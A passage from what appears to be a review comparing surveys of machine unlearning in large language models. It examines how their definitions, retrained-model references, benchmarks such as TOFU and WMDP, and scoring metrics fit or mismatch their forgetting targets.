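| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2024 | Obtaining a new model without the old one's "undesirable knowledge or behavior" | Model retrained without the forget set | Personal data, copyrighted text, false data, harmful tendencies, tasks | The formula fits the removal of listed items; other tests cover bias and tasks |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Eliminating the influence of "unlearning targets" and removing associated capabilities | None in the definition | Data points, concepts, private and copyrighted text, toxicity, bias, hallucination, hazardous capabilities | Good: each study appears with its own target and tests |
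| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Removing the influence of specific information while keeping the model useful | None | Private and copyrighted text, bias, hazardous knowledge, behaviors | Loose enough to fit everything, but one rating scale serves all targets |
| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | Coming as close as possible to the outputs of a retrained model | Retrained model's outputs | Training data or knowledge that is private, copyrighted or harmful | Fits TOFU and MUSE, but not WMDP or RWKU |
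| Qiu and colleagues, 2025 | Approximating a retrained model; in practice, no longer memorizing the forget set | Retrained model, later set aside | Text samples; entities such as people, books, biases and capabilities | Fits TOFU and MUSE, but not WMDP |
| Lizzo and Heck, January 2026 | Selectively removing information while keeping general usefulness | None for language models | Redundant skills, private and copyrighted information, bias, toxic replies, backdoors | Loose enough to fit everything, but the ranking of methods uses TOFU alone |
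| *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, March 2026 | Removing the influence of a subset of the training data | Retrained model | Copyrighted material, concepts, capabilities, harmful content | Poor for concepts and capabilities |
| *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, July 2026 | Making the model behave as if it had never seen the removed data | Retrained model, called "true forgetting" | Personal information, copyrighted text, hazardous knowledge, false associations, backdoors | Fits the deletion of records, but not hazardous knowledge |
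| Xu and colleagues, September 2026 | Removing a target's influence while preserving other capabilities | Retrained model for training data; other references for other targets | Content, knowledge, behaviors, capabilities, stored memories | Good |

By this reading, Xu and colleagues keep their targets apart throughout. Liu and colleagues mostly do, as do Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. The surveys by Ren and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues contain a mismatch, as does *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Li and colleagues and Lizzo and Heck avoid a mismatch because their definitions are loose enough to fit any target, but they borrow evidence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* contains a mismatch and also borrows evidence.

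According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Le-Khac and Truong's 2025 survey formulates the problem in terms of four objectives: effectiveness, efficiency, usefulness and robustness. Those objectives could apply to any target, so they don't place the survey in any of these groups.

### Surveys that keep their targets apart

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues sort forgetting requests into five types. A *general request* comes from someone using the right to erasure. European law doesn't prescribe what the person has to submit. A list of prompts might be enough, but forgetting is easier to check if the person supplies the document to be forgotten, because a tester can then test the model with its text.

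An *item removal request* is a request to remove one or more data points, such as rows in a spreadsheet or pictures in a collection. A single word usually means little on its own, so for a language model the item may be a sentence or a whole document. A *feature or concept removal request* covers everything about a subject, such as Harry Potter, however many documents mention it.

A *class removal request* makes sense mainly for classifiers. In a face recognition system, each class is one person, and removing the class leaves the system unable to identify that person. A text generator's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so this type of request hardly applies to chatbots. Finally, a *task removal request* is a request to remove an ability the model learned in fine-tuning, such as summarizing text or writing code.

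Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give harmful tendencies as a reason for forgetting, but the list has no clear place for them. A habit of writing insults is neither an item nor a task that anyone taught the model, and it is hardly a concept. They compensate by matching tests to requests, suggesting fairness measures for bias, task benchmarks for tasks, and membership inference (guessing whether a text was in the training data) for privacy and copyright. A reader who follows this advice won't take a low score in code writing as evidence that the model has forgotten someone's address. The advice on copyright is doubtful, though, because they also say that copyright protects wording, and a model may show signs of having trained on a book without ever reproducing a line of it.

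Their formulas are narrower than their list. They define the forget set as part of the training data and compare the unlearned model with one retrained without that set, but a page later they say that the forget set need not come from the training data. If none of it did, retraining without it would reproduce the original model, apart from random variation, and doing nothing would count as exact unlearning under their formula. The mismatch is mild, because they offer the other tests for cases in which the formal guarantee cannot be achieved.

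Liu and colleagues put data influence and capabilities into one definition, but they separate them again in their table of studies. The table lists each study's target, its tests within the unlearning scope and its tests outside it. One study targets private information and tests with prompts designed to extract training data, while another targets toxic content and tests with prompts that tend to elicit it. An asterisk marks studies that aim to match a retrained model, because retraining a large language model to check the result is impractical. The asterisk therefore shows where a study's goal goes beyond its tests. One of the marked studies, from 2022, had no test of unlearning.

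Liu and colleagues slip once, in their introduction, where they describe WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as measuring a reduction in the model's capability to generate harmful content. Xu and colleagues more accurately say that it measures answers to questions about hazardous knowledge, not harmful action. Liu and colleagues wrote in the year WMDP came out, and the rest of their survey doesn't depend on that description.

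Xu and colleagues are the most careful to keep targets separate. They use the retrained model as a reference only for removing training data, and they ask for an explicit target and reference when a request concerns a fact or capability of unknown origin. Their table of 15 benchmarks lists each one's target, such as "synthetic author facts" for TOFU and "hazard proxy" for WMDP. They also name the benchmark when they compare methods. For example, they report that one method for making small, efficient updates reduced average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for another method. They discuss its TOFU results separately. They decline to rank a method that makes answers less likely against one that deletes stored memories, because the two change different things.

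### One definition for every target

Ren and colleagues conclude from their retrained-model definition that the unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forgotten data and keep all its other knowledge. The first requirement does not follow from the definition, and it is closer to concept removal than to the document deletion that the definition began with. In the lighthouse example, a model retrained without the novel's ten documents still answered 80% of the questions about the book. An unlearned model would have to score about 80% to match it, but near zero to reveal as little as possible.

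Ren and colleagues later introduce four benchmarks, and their definition fits two of them. TOFU and MUSE come with a known forget set and a retrained model. RWKU gives a method only the name of a famous person, and WMDP has no retrained model to serve as the reference. Ren and colleagues see the underlying problem, since they ask what a user should submit in practice and observe that abstract concepts are vague while documents supplied by users vary in quality. They looked for an answer in commercial products but, in 2025, found none that explicitly offered unlearning.

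The mismatch is easier to see in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, where the retrained model is the "gold standard" but the formula for effectiveness doesn't use it:

maximize Dist(F(D_f; θ), F(D_f; θ_u))

Here F(D_f; θ) is the original model's output on the forget set, F(D_f; θ_u) is the unlearned model's output, and Dist measures how different they are. The unlearned model scores better the further its output is from the original's. Suppose the original model answers 95% of the questions about the lighthouse novel. A model that answers none of them will tend to score better than one that answers 80%, even though the gold standard also answers 80%.

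The same survey contrasts older machine learning, where the targets were particular data points, with language models, where they are often concepts, capabilities or harmful content spread throughout the data. It also includes learned biases and writing styles among the things that complete unlearning must remove. This describes the field fairly, but the formal definition covers only a subset of the training data, and no subset corresponds to a writing style that the model could have picked up from thousands of authors.

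Qiu and colleagues show how such a gap can develop in stages. They start with a retrained model and a forget set taken from the training data. They then distinguish two kinds of removal request: *sample-level* requests cover particular text sequences, and *entity-level* requests cover all knowledge about an entity. An entity can be concrete, like a person or a book, or abstract, like a bias or a capability. Researchers usually turn an entity-level request into a sample-level one by collecting or generating texts related to the entity and using them as the forget set.

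Suppose the entity is the lighthouse novel, and a developer writes 20 questions and answers about it. An unlearning method makes the model fail all 20 questions, but the model still correctly answers a 21st, about the keeper's brother. The developer has fulfilled the sample request but not the entity request it was supposed to represent. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that entity requests are much harder, partly because facts about one entity are connected to facts about others. But reducing an entity request to a sample request replaces the original target with a set of examples, so any later result applies to those examples rather than to the entity.

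Next, they set the retrained model aside because it is usually impossible to build. They replace it with a goal that they say they extrapolated from the same principles: the model should "no longer memorize content from the unlearn set while preserving all other content". The two halves of this goal conflict when the same content appears both inside and outside the unlearn set. The murderer's name is in the ten documents that contain the novel and also in the reviews, and the new goal, unlike the retrained model, doesn't settle whether the name should be forgotten or preserved.

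They also describe benchmarks such as WMDP as requiring a model to erase knowledge whether or not it was there originally. That cannot fit a definition in which the forget set is part of the training data. They cite WMDP for requests to forget particular texts, list it among 18 existing benchmarks, and cite it again under "Unlearning beyond Data" in a discussion of future work. They count 17 studies that had already used it.

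Qiu and colleagues nonetheless acknowledge that researchers disagree about what an unlearned model should do. Some want it simply to avoid the forgotten content, others want it to say "I don't know", and others want it to give the answers a retrained model would give, even if those are wrong. They say these differences make evaluation inconsistent and imprecise. They also list the choice of forget set as an open problem, since existing ways of choosing one rely on manual analysis of each subject.

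### Results that move from one target to another

A mismatch between targets may do little harm if readers notice it. Using evidence about one target to support a claim about another is worse, because it can mislead readers about what a method does.

Li and colleagues usefully distinguish two experimental set-ups. In *fine-tuning-then-unlearning*, researchers first teach a model new facts and then remove them, as in TOFU. In *direct unlearning*, they try to remove something the model learned in pre-training, as in WMDP and RWKU. The two set-ups may give different results. Ren and colleagues point out that recently fine-tuned facts can fade with any further training, so an experimenter may credit an unlearning method with forgetting that would have happened anyway.

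But their table rates methods for "robust forgetting" without a column for the target or the set-up. Reinforcement learning gets a medium rating, and their main example of it is Quark, which reduces toxicity and repetition. Locating and changing particular neurons gets a high rating, and one of their examples removes private information. A reader can't tell whether the ratings differ because toxicity is harder to remove than private information or because one method is better than the other.

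Li and colleagues also rate gradient ascent as high for robust forgetting. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* rates plain gradient ascent as low for robustness against attackers, and Ren and colleagues conclude that it mostly hides knowledge. A developer with a dangerous model who read only Li and colleagues' table might choose gradient ascent for the robustness that others say it lacks.

Lizzo and Heck list a wide range of targets, including toxic replies, biased reasoning and backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker). They compare methods only on TOFU, using forget sets containing 1%, 5% and 10% of its facts about invented authors. Negative preference optimization and their own method, UNLEARN, both forget well at all three sizes. UNLEARN also keeps nearly all its usefulness, while negative preference optimization loses usefulness as the forget set grows. They conclude that it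 is important to isolate the part of a model's parameters specific to a task.

The results support that conclusion for facts about invented authors that a model has just learned in fine-tuning, but not for toxic replies or backdoors. Lizzo and Heck had some evidence for a second target because they also tested UNLEARN on removing whole tasks, such as school mathematics, but the ranking doesn't include it.

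Lizzo and Heck's account of the TOFU score also shows what can go wrong when the reference model is left out. In TOFU, a high p-value means that the unlearned model shows no clear difference from the retrained model. Lizzo and Heck describe the comparison as one with the *original* model, yet still read a high value as strong forgetting. A test built from that description would give a perfect score to a developer who did nothing, because the two models would be identical. The description is probably a slip in wording, since their reading of the scores makes sense only for a comparison with the retrained model.

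*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* has both a mismatch and borrowed evidence. It distinguishes three levels of success: suppressing a behavior, weakening the model's internal representation of the target, and "true forgetting", which means behaving like a model trained from scratch without the forget set. It sets a minimum level for each threat: suppression for copyrighted text, weakened representations for personal information, and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge.

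The requirement for hazardous knowledge conflates forgetting a set of documents with removing the knowledge in them. A model retrained without a list of virology papers has, by definition, truly forgotten those papers, but it may have learned the same virology from other sources. The survey also describes true forgetting as a state in which the target knowledge no longer exists in the parameters. The two descriptions agree only if the forget set contains every document from which the model could learn the subject, and in that case the task is concept removal.

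The main evidence that no current method achieves true forgetting has the same problem. In one attack, researchers brought an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. This shows that the unlearning had hidden knowledge without removing it, which matters to a safety team, but it doesn't by itself show how far the model was from the retrained reference. Suppose a model retrained without the papers in the forget set would score 63%, because other texts contain nearly the same information. Then the recovered score is close to what true forgetting would produce, and the low score before the attack was further from it. The claim is very likely right, but it needs a comparison with a retrained model.

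The same survey recommends that unlearning remove only the *marginal* contribution of the forget set, meaning what it adds to the rest of the data. It discusses a method that compares next-word predictions based on all the data with predictions based on the retained data alone, and suppresses the difference. This is sensible for a customer's record, but when the target is hazardous knowledge, it contradicts the survey's own requirement. If two textbooks teach the same dangerous procedure and only one is in the forget set, that book's marginal contribution may be close to zero, so the method would leave the procedure in the model.

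Ren and colleagues cite a finding that unlearning a random 5% of the forget set can work about as well as unlearning all of it, and take this as a sign that existing evaluations may overestimate the need to forget the whole set. Suppose the forget set contains 1,000 articles on one subject, and unlearning 50 of them lowers the model's score on a quiz about that subject as much as unlearning all 1,000. That result is useful to someone who wants to remove the subject. But if the articles belong to 1,000 people who each asked for their own to be deleted, the quiz can't show whether the model still recites the other 950. Ren and colleagues' definition concerns the whole forget set. Xu and colleagues interpret this kind of result more cautiously, concluding that a few tokens can produce apparent success.

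Ren and colleagues also describe an experiment whose evidence does match its claim. Researchers compared a model's internal activations for three groups of invented authors from TOFU: those it had to forget, those it had to retain, and those it had never seen. All three groups came from the same source, so their activations should look alike if the model has no special memory of any of them. After unlearning, the activations for the retained and unseen authors were still close together, but those for the forgotten authors were far from both. A model retrained without the forgotten authors should treat them like the unseen ones. The unlearned model recognized them, and the researchers concluded that it was using them as a signal to answer badly.

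### What conflation costs

Yoon and colleagues found that several papers used TOFU without its retrained model, which is the clearest example of the damage done by conflating targets. A hypothetical example shows how this omission can lead researchers to rank the wrong method first.

A common measure of forgetting is word overlap, usually a version of a metric called ROUGE:

word overlap = words of the true answer that appear in the reply ÷ words in the true answer

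Liu and colleagues give an example from TOFU in which the model is asked to name a geology author born in Karachi and answers, "The author's name is Hina Ameen." A retrained model has had no training data about her but has learned the usual form of such answers, so it might reply, "The author's name is Bilal Qureshi." Four of the six words match, so the overlap is about 0.67 despite the model's lack of data about her. "I don't know" has an overlap of zero.

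Suppose the retrained model averages 0.30 over all the questions about forgotten authors. Two unlearning methods produce these results:

| Model | Word overlap | Distance from the retrained model | Rank if lower overlap is better | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every question | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Invents plausible answers | 0.27 | 0.03 | 2 | 1 |

The rule that lower is better ranks the refusing model higher, even though it is ten times as far from the reference. That ranking may suit a developer who only wants the model to stop outputting the data, but it is wrong for one who promised to delete the data. If a paper reports only the overlap, neither developer can see how far each model is from the reference.

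Qiu and colleagues count 47 studies that used ROUGE and 19 that used the truth ratio, which TOFU compares with the retrained model's. ROUGE can also be part of a sound test if researchers report the retrained model's score too. Qiu and colleagues note that ROUGE gives every word the same weight, and they describe an alternative that compares only key entities, such as names. On that measure, both models above could score zero for the question about Hina Ameen. This would remove the false advantage of refusing, but the score would not distinguish the model that refuses from the one that makes things up.

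Membership tests suit deleted examples better than concepts, as Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction implies. RWKU includes them even though its target is everything a model knows about a famous person.

A model that has lost a concept might fail such a test. If it had lost the concept of a particular footballer, it would predict any text about him poorly, whether or not the text was in its training data. An auditor who compared the training texts about him with unseen articles about other players could mistake the difference for a trace of training. To avoid this, the auditor would have to use unseen texts about the same footballer, or compare the model with one that was never trained on texts about him.

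Changing what goes into the overall score can also change the target without anyone saying so. OpenUnlearning, a project that tests methods under matched conditions, combines TOFU scores for memorization, privacy and usefulness. Xu and colleagues report that SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, ranked above RMU overall because RMU lost usefulness, although RMU suppressed memorization more. OpenUnlearning also produced the ranking that reversed in favor of GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent, when the researchers left privacy out.

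The overall score is a harmonic mean, which punishes a single bad result severely:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/M + 1/P + 1/U)

where M, P and U are the scores for memorization, privacy and usefulness, and higher is better for each. With invented numbers, two methods might compare like this:

| Method | M | P | U | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suppression | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
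| Moderate forgetting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Both rankings are valid. Including privacy in the score favors a model that resembles one retrained without the data, while leaving it out favors a model that reveals little of that data and stays useful. A hospital that has promised to delete a patient's letter needs the ranking with privacy, but the airline with the leaked discount code could use the one without it. A survey that reports only "the best method on TOFU" has chosen one of these rankings for the reader.

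### When breadth is a good defense

A survey author can reply that a survey should cover whatever researchers call unlearning. A reader who looks up Quark in a survey of unlearning expects to find it. A survey limited to work that uses a retrained model as its reference would be more consistent but less useful to a safety team, because it would have to leave out WMDP and most research on hazardous knowledge.

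This is a good reply to the charge of mismatch if the authors present the strict definition as the definition of one task and then say what else they cover. Xu and colleagues do this in a few sentences. Qiu and colleagues could as easily have said that their formula describes sample-level requests and that other targets need other standards. Without such a statement, readers will reasonably assume that every method in the survey aims to match the retrained model, with varying success. RMU does not aim for this, since it scrambles activations in a way that no retraining would.

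A survey may be obliged to include a paper on toxicity, but that is not a reason to judge the paper's method by a test on invented authors. Lizzo and Heck relied on TOFU for a practical reason, since its standard forget and retain sets allow a consistent comparison. It is also the benchmark that most researchers report. In Qiu and colleagues' tally, 31 studies used it, nearly twice as many as used WMDP. A ranking on TOFU is useful, but the survey should label it as a ranking of methods for removing recently learned facts.

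Results may still carry over from one target to another in practice, since gradient ascent applies the same formula to a phone number and a virology paper. The evidence so far is mixed. RMU was far better than three older methods on WMDP, but it ranked below SimNPO on TOFU. The competitors were different, so this isn't a direct reversal. A better check would use studies that ran the same methods on both benchmarks. Seven studies in Qiu and colleagues' tally used both, and a survey could compare how they ranked their methods on each.
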